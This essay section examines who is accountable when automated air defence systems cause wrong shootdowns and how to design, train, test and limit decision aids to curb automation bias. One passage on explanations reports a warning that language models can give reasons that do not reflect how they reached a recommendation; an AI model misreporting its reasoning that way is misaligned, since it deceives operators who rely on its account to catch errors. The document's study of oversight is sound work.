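### Who answers for a wrong shot?

A state is responsible in international law for what its forces do, whether a person or a program chose the target. But it can pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air flight 655. In 1992 an American appeals court had already dismissed families' claims against the government and the companies that built Aegis, because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat.

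It is hard to convict someone for an honest mistake, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. A commander can also be guilty of crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine does not fit software errors well, because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander may still be at fault for using a system he knew was dangerous.

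Military discipline has a lower threshold because it can punish carelessness, but it tends to fall on the person closest to the shot. The Army board in the Hornet case recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, not for those who had designed the automatic mode or shortened the training. After flight 752, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the missile vehicle and nine others to prison, and victims' families complained that the court had spared senior officials.

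Directive 3000.09 spreads the duty of care more widely, to everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon. When fire is automatic, the commander who switched it on and chose the limits should answer for those choices, and the crew should answer for not stopping a shot if it had the time and information to do so. Those who approved the software should answer for faults they knew about but did not disclose. Bode and Watts write that air defence operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail". If an officer had only 19 seconds to decide and was given a wrong label, most of the blame for the shot probably belongs to the people who decided how the system would work, because they had months to do so.

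## What makes a decision aid safer to use in command?

The people who design, buy and test a command system decide what the crew sees, how it trains and when it may use the software. In their CSET study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues trace over-reliance to the user, the technical design and the organisation. They recommend requiring users to qualify on the system, and perhaps to requalify when it changes. They also recommend that designers keep to a consistent approach and explain any departure from it, and that organisations review their rules as the technology changes.

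A fix at one level can fail because of a problem at another. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could misuse the automatic steering and stop paying attention. It sent out software with more prominent warnings, but drivers did not have to take any training and could easily ignore the written summary. Four months later, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the change had worked.

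Researchers have tested few safeguards on air defence crews. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, in which people usually have more time and less to lose.

### Showing where a track comes from

The display should show which sensors support a track and when one of them last measured the object. If the last measurement of a jet flying at 200 m/s is 30 seconds old, the display can draw a circle with a radius of 6 km around the last measured position instead of a sharp symbol on the predicted course. It should also mark any report that is a copy of another.

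*The AI Danger In the Making*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical fields unless it meets several conditions. One is that users can see the AI's current mode, its goals, how well it is performing and how well it can handle the situation ahead. A standing warning on the display that IFF was unreliable would have given the *Gettysburg*'s new watch information that nobody had passed on.

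Showing the source, age and reliability of every track clutters the display, and nobody can read those details for 200 tracks at once. The display might instead give full details only for tracks that the software proposes to engage, and mark the others only when their data is old or contradictory.

Showing people whether a decision aid's sources agree can make them more likely to follow wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's conclusion from each source. Those who saw that the two conclusions agreed followed the advice more, whether or not it was right. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

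The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. But in air defence, agreement between independent sensors is a good reason to trust a label. For a crew, the more worrying result is that people ignored the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the advice's reliability. They have not tested this, and a crew might treat the lack of a warning as confirmation, even with only one sensor working. Always showing the number of independent sensors would reduce that risk.

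### Calibrated confidence

Software is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it labels 100 test tracks hostile, each with 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 90 of them are hostile. If only 70 are, the display should show 70%, and engineers can use the test results to correct the stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and often wrong when their confidence is high.

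Overconfident software can change whether a crew should fire. In the earlier example of a possible airliner, firing was justified only if the chance that the track was hostile exceeded 95%. A displayed 97% would support firing, but if the software is overconfident, the true figure might be 85%, which is too low to justify it.

Calibration alone does not make software useful. If 1% of tracks are hostile, a program that gives every track a 1% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but does not help the crew distinguish hostile tracks from the others. The calibration also holds only for conditions like those of the test.

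*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests wording probabilities so that such conditions are visible. Software could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising. For a track, the display might read "In tests with working IFF, 90 of 100 tracks like this were hostile", which prompts the officer to ask whether IFF is working now. Crews would not have time to read that sentence for each of twenty missiles, so they would need to learn a short form in training.

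*AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which people made better decisions when they saw a range of uncertainty as well as a single estimate. In its own experiment, however, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers, so a crew may disregard even a well-calibrated confidence figure.

### When explanations help

An explanation such as "hostile because it is descending and gives no IFF reply" should help an officer notice a bad reason, but people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. It also cites an experiment in which people coped best with wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Asking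 crews which display they prefer is therefore a poor test of safety.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors got 66% of those questions wrong and the lay participants 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions than people who saw them, whether the AI gave only its answer, added its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text.

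In the used-car experiment, explanations made people's decisions more accurate. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people could score better by following its advice more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but explanations did not improve it further.

Explanations may do more to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who had first chosen the wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 77% of the time when it came with a written explanation, more often than when it came without one. Among people with experience, the figure was 51%, about the average for the whole study. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. In a control post, this would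 mean showing an officer arguments for a label they may have good reason to doubt.

The content of the explanation probably matters most. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that showing people where and why an AI might fail helps them more than a general account of its reasoning. For example, "This label depends on the missing IFF reply" lets the officer check the IFF equipment. Explanations from language models are less reliable, since Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can generate reasons that do not reflect how they reached the recommendation.

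### Judging before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them weigh the evidence themselves. One remedy of the second kind, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing", might require an officer to identify a track before the software shows its label. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

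In the earlier queue example, three tracks arrive each minute and the operator spends 15 seconds on each. The operator could not keep up if a first judgement added ten seconds to every track. If only one track in ten needed it, the average time to clear a track would rise from 60 seconds to about 80.

The crew should make this extra check when a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the object could be a crewed aircraft, or when the evidence is close to the threshold for firing. The software's confidence cannot be the only test, because Patriot's software showed the Tornado as a missile with no indication of uncertainty. A known IFF fault, a friendly aircraft missing nearby or the sudden appearance of a track should also trigger a check. A few random checks on the remaining tracks would keep the crew in practice and might reveal errors that these triggers miss.

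In Skitka's experiment, pairs who saw the same advice made about as many errors as people working alone. A battery could hide the system's label from the assistant, who would identify the track from the radar data while the officer looked at the recommendation. If they disagreed, the crew would look for a third source. The commander would decide beforehand what to do if there was no time to find one. This arrangement is untested and could encourage algorithm aversion, because the assistant will already have settled on an answer.

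### More help when the crew is busy

Adaptive automation has to detect when the operator is busy. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes estimating workload from physiological signals and the operator's behaviour, so that the machine can adapt. Hallenberg and Palmgren's display filter helped radar operators only when they were busy, which supports adapting to workload.

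Poorly chosen thresholds can make the help switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the help starts when the operator is busy more than 75% of the time and stops below 70%. At 3.2 tracks a minute and 15 seconds each, the operator is busy 80% of the time, so the help starts. It cuts each decision to 10 seconds, which reduces the busy time to 53%, so the help stops and the operator is again busy 80% of the time. If the help stopped only below 40%, it would stay on until fewer than 2.4 tracks a minute were arriving. The operator could then manage alone, busy less than 60% of the time.

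A sudden handover is more dangerous. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. Kahn and colleagues write that the many alerts that followed made it extremely hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. If air defence software suddenly returned 12 tracks to an operator who needs 15 seconds for each, the operator would have three minutes of work at once.

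The software can reduce this problem by giving a clear warning, then finishing the tracks it has already started and handing back only new ones. That works for a planned change but not for a failure. The authority to fire should not change automatically with workload, because a director may not know which mode the batteries are in, as happened in the Hornet shootdown. It is safer for the software to adjust the display's filtering as workload changes and to leave any change of firing mode to a person.

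Quiet periods are a good time to hand automated tasks back to people. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated monitoring task to people in a flight simulation for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, these people detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never done the task by hand. A battery could do the same during a long shift, but this would make the quiet hours more tiring.

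### Training for wrong advice

Crews should learn where the software fails as well as how to operate it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research in which people could cope with imperfect automation if someone had warned them what errors to expect and why. Below about 75% reliability, though, the automation was worse than having none. With this training, a crew might trust a missile label on a very fast, steeply falling track but doubt the same label on an aircraft descending near a return route. The army first has to find these failures by testing the system beyond the conditions in which it works well.

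Exercises should include unannounced wrong advice from the aid. Some of these errors should be missing alerts, since Skitka's students learned to follow fewer wrong instructions but still overlooked just as many events. Hawley and colleagues warn that crews treat surprises as routine if they meet them too often, and that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group. Instructors therefore need many scenarios, as well as time afterwards to explain why each decision was right or wrong, including the lucky guesses.

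In some exercises, instructors should switch off a data link, IFF or the weapon recommendations in the middle of an attack. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether beginners should first learn on less automated equipment. A good argument for doing so is that software that filters the display can hide the patterns a beginner needs to learn.

Handovers between watches need practice too, and the best evidence comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a standard way to hand over patients. Medical errors fell by 23%, and spoken handovers took about as long as before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. In a control post, a standard handover would cover faulty equipment, friendly aircraft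 still in the air, the firing mode and the current rules.

Junior crew members also need the standing to challenge an order. Hawley and colleagues recommend training like the aviation industry's crew resource management, which teaches crews to use everybody's knowledge. They describe organisations, such as air traffic control centres, in which decisions pass to the person with the most expertise regardless of rank. A battery could let any crew member call for a pause before launch and require the officer to answer. Salas and colleagues reviewed these courses in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (2006). Trainees liked them, but the evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed, and the review could not establish whether safety had improved.

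All this takes longer than the U.S. Army has usually allowed. Hawley and colleagues found that a new Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months, compared with at least 31 months for an Israeli one and 28 to 40 months for an American air traffic controller. They also cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, and eight months of full-time work is about 1,400 hours. These figures are twenty years old, and the longer periods include ordinary service in a unit. Hawley and colleagues do not show that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, but eight months leaves little time to train for rare failures.

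### Testing the crew and the machine together

Good software and a good crew do not necessarily work well together. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Evaluators therefore have to measure both the software's accuracy and the decisions the crew makes with it.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), like the West Point study, has people answer before and after seeing the advice. It measures reliance only when the first answer and the advice differ, which avoids the West Point study's counting problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly, so a questionnaire about trust could not replace this procedure.

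The procedure leaves out cases in which the person and the software agree from the start. But a friendly aircraft is in the greatest danger when both mistake it for a missile, so the test must also record friendly aircraft attacked, hostile aircraft missed and the time taken.

Such tests must be large to cover rare cases. Suppose evaluators want 95% confidence that crews attack fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed. The crews would have to face about 300 such aircraft without attacking any. With five in each simulated raid, that takes 60 raids. A single crew would soon learn to expect these aircraft, so it would be better to give 15 crews four raids each and mix in other raids that contain no friendly aircraft.

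Evaluators cannot test every combination of jamming, mass attack, sensor failure and crew fatigue, but they could start with those that have already caused problems, such as an IFF fault during a change of watch while friendly aircraft are returning.

Software updates can invalidate earlier test results. Boeing added software to the 737 Max to help keep it stable but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues report that pilots had not reacted as Boeing's hazard assessment assumed. After an update to a command system, evaluators can run recorded attacks through the old and new versions and list every label or recommendation that differs. If the changes affect what the crew sees or does, the crew needs new training and a new test.

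The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that checking accuracy under expected conditions works for a classifier, because operators can in principle verify an identification and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. Language models that help plan operations are harder to test. An investigator can find out whether a track was an airliner, but there may be no single correct plan to compare with the model's proposal.

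### Limits on use

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its data supports its conclusions, and what the person and machine can do together. They note that software trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. A drone classifier tested over desert may also fail over a city, so crews should treat it as unproven there.

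Commanders can set such limits for each function. A unit might keep the software that merges tracks and switch off the part that labels them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for judging particular military systems and their uses instead of "AI" in general.

A rule for switching something off needs a trigger that the crew can measure. Suppose the crew knows from flight plans or voice contact that 40 aircraft in the air are friendly, and the network normally labels 99% of them correctly. The crew could stop counting a missing label as evidence of hostility when three or more of the 40 lack one. With the network working normally and labels failing independently, three or more would be missing less than 1% of the time. If a fault reduced the labelled share to 70%, at least three would almost certainly be missing.

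Probasco and colleagues want commanders to be able to withdraw a system as conditions change, much as they already adjust the weapons control status. They also recommend qualifying operators, repeatedly certifying whole units, appointing an AI safety officer in each unit and recording incidents for developers and other users. Commanders need to know what the tests covered to set sensible limits, so Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks.

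These proposals are sensible, but Probasco and colleagues offer no trial showing that they reduce mistakes. An AI safety officer adds a post to units already short of people, and switching off a function returns its work to the crew. Limits may also loosen under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report that Israeli forces checked the output of AI targeting systems extensively before October 2023 but afterwards stopped checking each target. An armed force should therefore decide in advance who may relax a limit, and record each time someone does.

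### Checking one proposed engagement

Suppose the software recommends firing at a low-flying object 40 km from a base and gives it a 92% chance of being hostile. With the speeds and 5 km limit from the earlier cruise missile example, the crew has about 134 seconds in which to launch. The findings and times below are invented.

| Check | What the crew finds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| How long is there? | 134 seconds | 5 |
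| What does the assistant think, without seeing the label? | A cruise missile or a low-flying jet | 10 |
| Which sensors support the track, and how old is the data? | One radar, two seconds ago; a second report is only a copy | 5 |
| Is any equipment faulty? | The previous watch recorded an IFF fault | 5 |
| Is a friendly aircraft missing? | One fighter has not returned | 15 |
| Could the track be that fighter? | A controller tells the fighter to turn and the pilot confirms, but the track flies straight on | 35 |
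| What will the next order do? | The battery is in approval mode, so it will fire only when the officer confirms | 5 |
| Does anyone object? | No | 5 |

The IFF fault changes the probability most. A 92% chance that the object is a missile means odds of 11.5 to 1, but the software had multiplied the odds by 10 because the object gave no IFF reply. If the fault means the missing reply is no evidence either way, the odds fall to 1.15 to 1, a probability of about 53%. If the commander considers losing the fighter four times as bad as the damage the missile would do, firing is justified only when the probability of a missile is above 80%, so the officer should hold fire and keep checking.

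The turn provides the missing evidence. Suppose a missile would fly straight on 95% of the time, while a fighter whose pilot had confirmed a turn would appear to fly straight on only 5% of the time. Because the track flew straight on, the odds that it is a missile rise 19-fold to about 22 to 1, a probability of 96%, and the officer can fire. The checks have taken 85 seconds, which leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. If the track had turned when the fighter did, the officer should have held fire, whatever the software recommended.

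With only 19 seconds, the crew could not contact the fighter and wait for it to turn. They would need to know about the IFF fault, the missing aircraft and the firing mode before the track appeared. Even then, the chance that the object was hostile would be only 53%, so by the commander's own values the officer should hold fire and accept that a missile may hit the base. The commander could have avoided that choice by keeping returning aircraft away from that approach.
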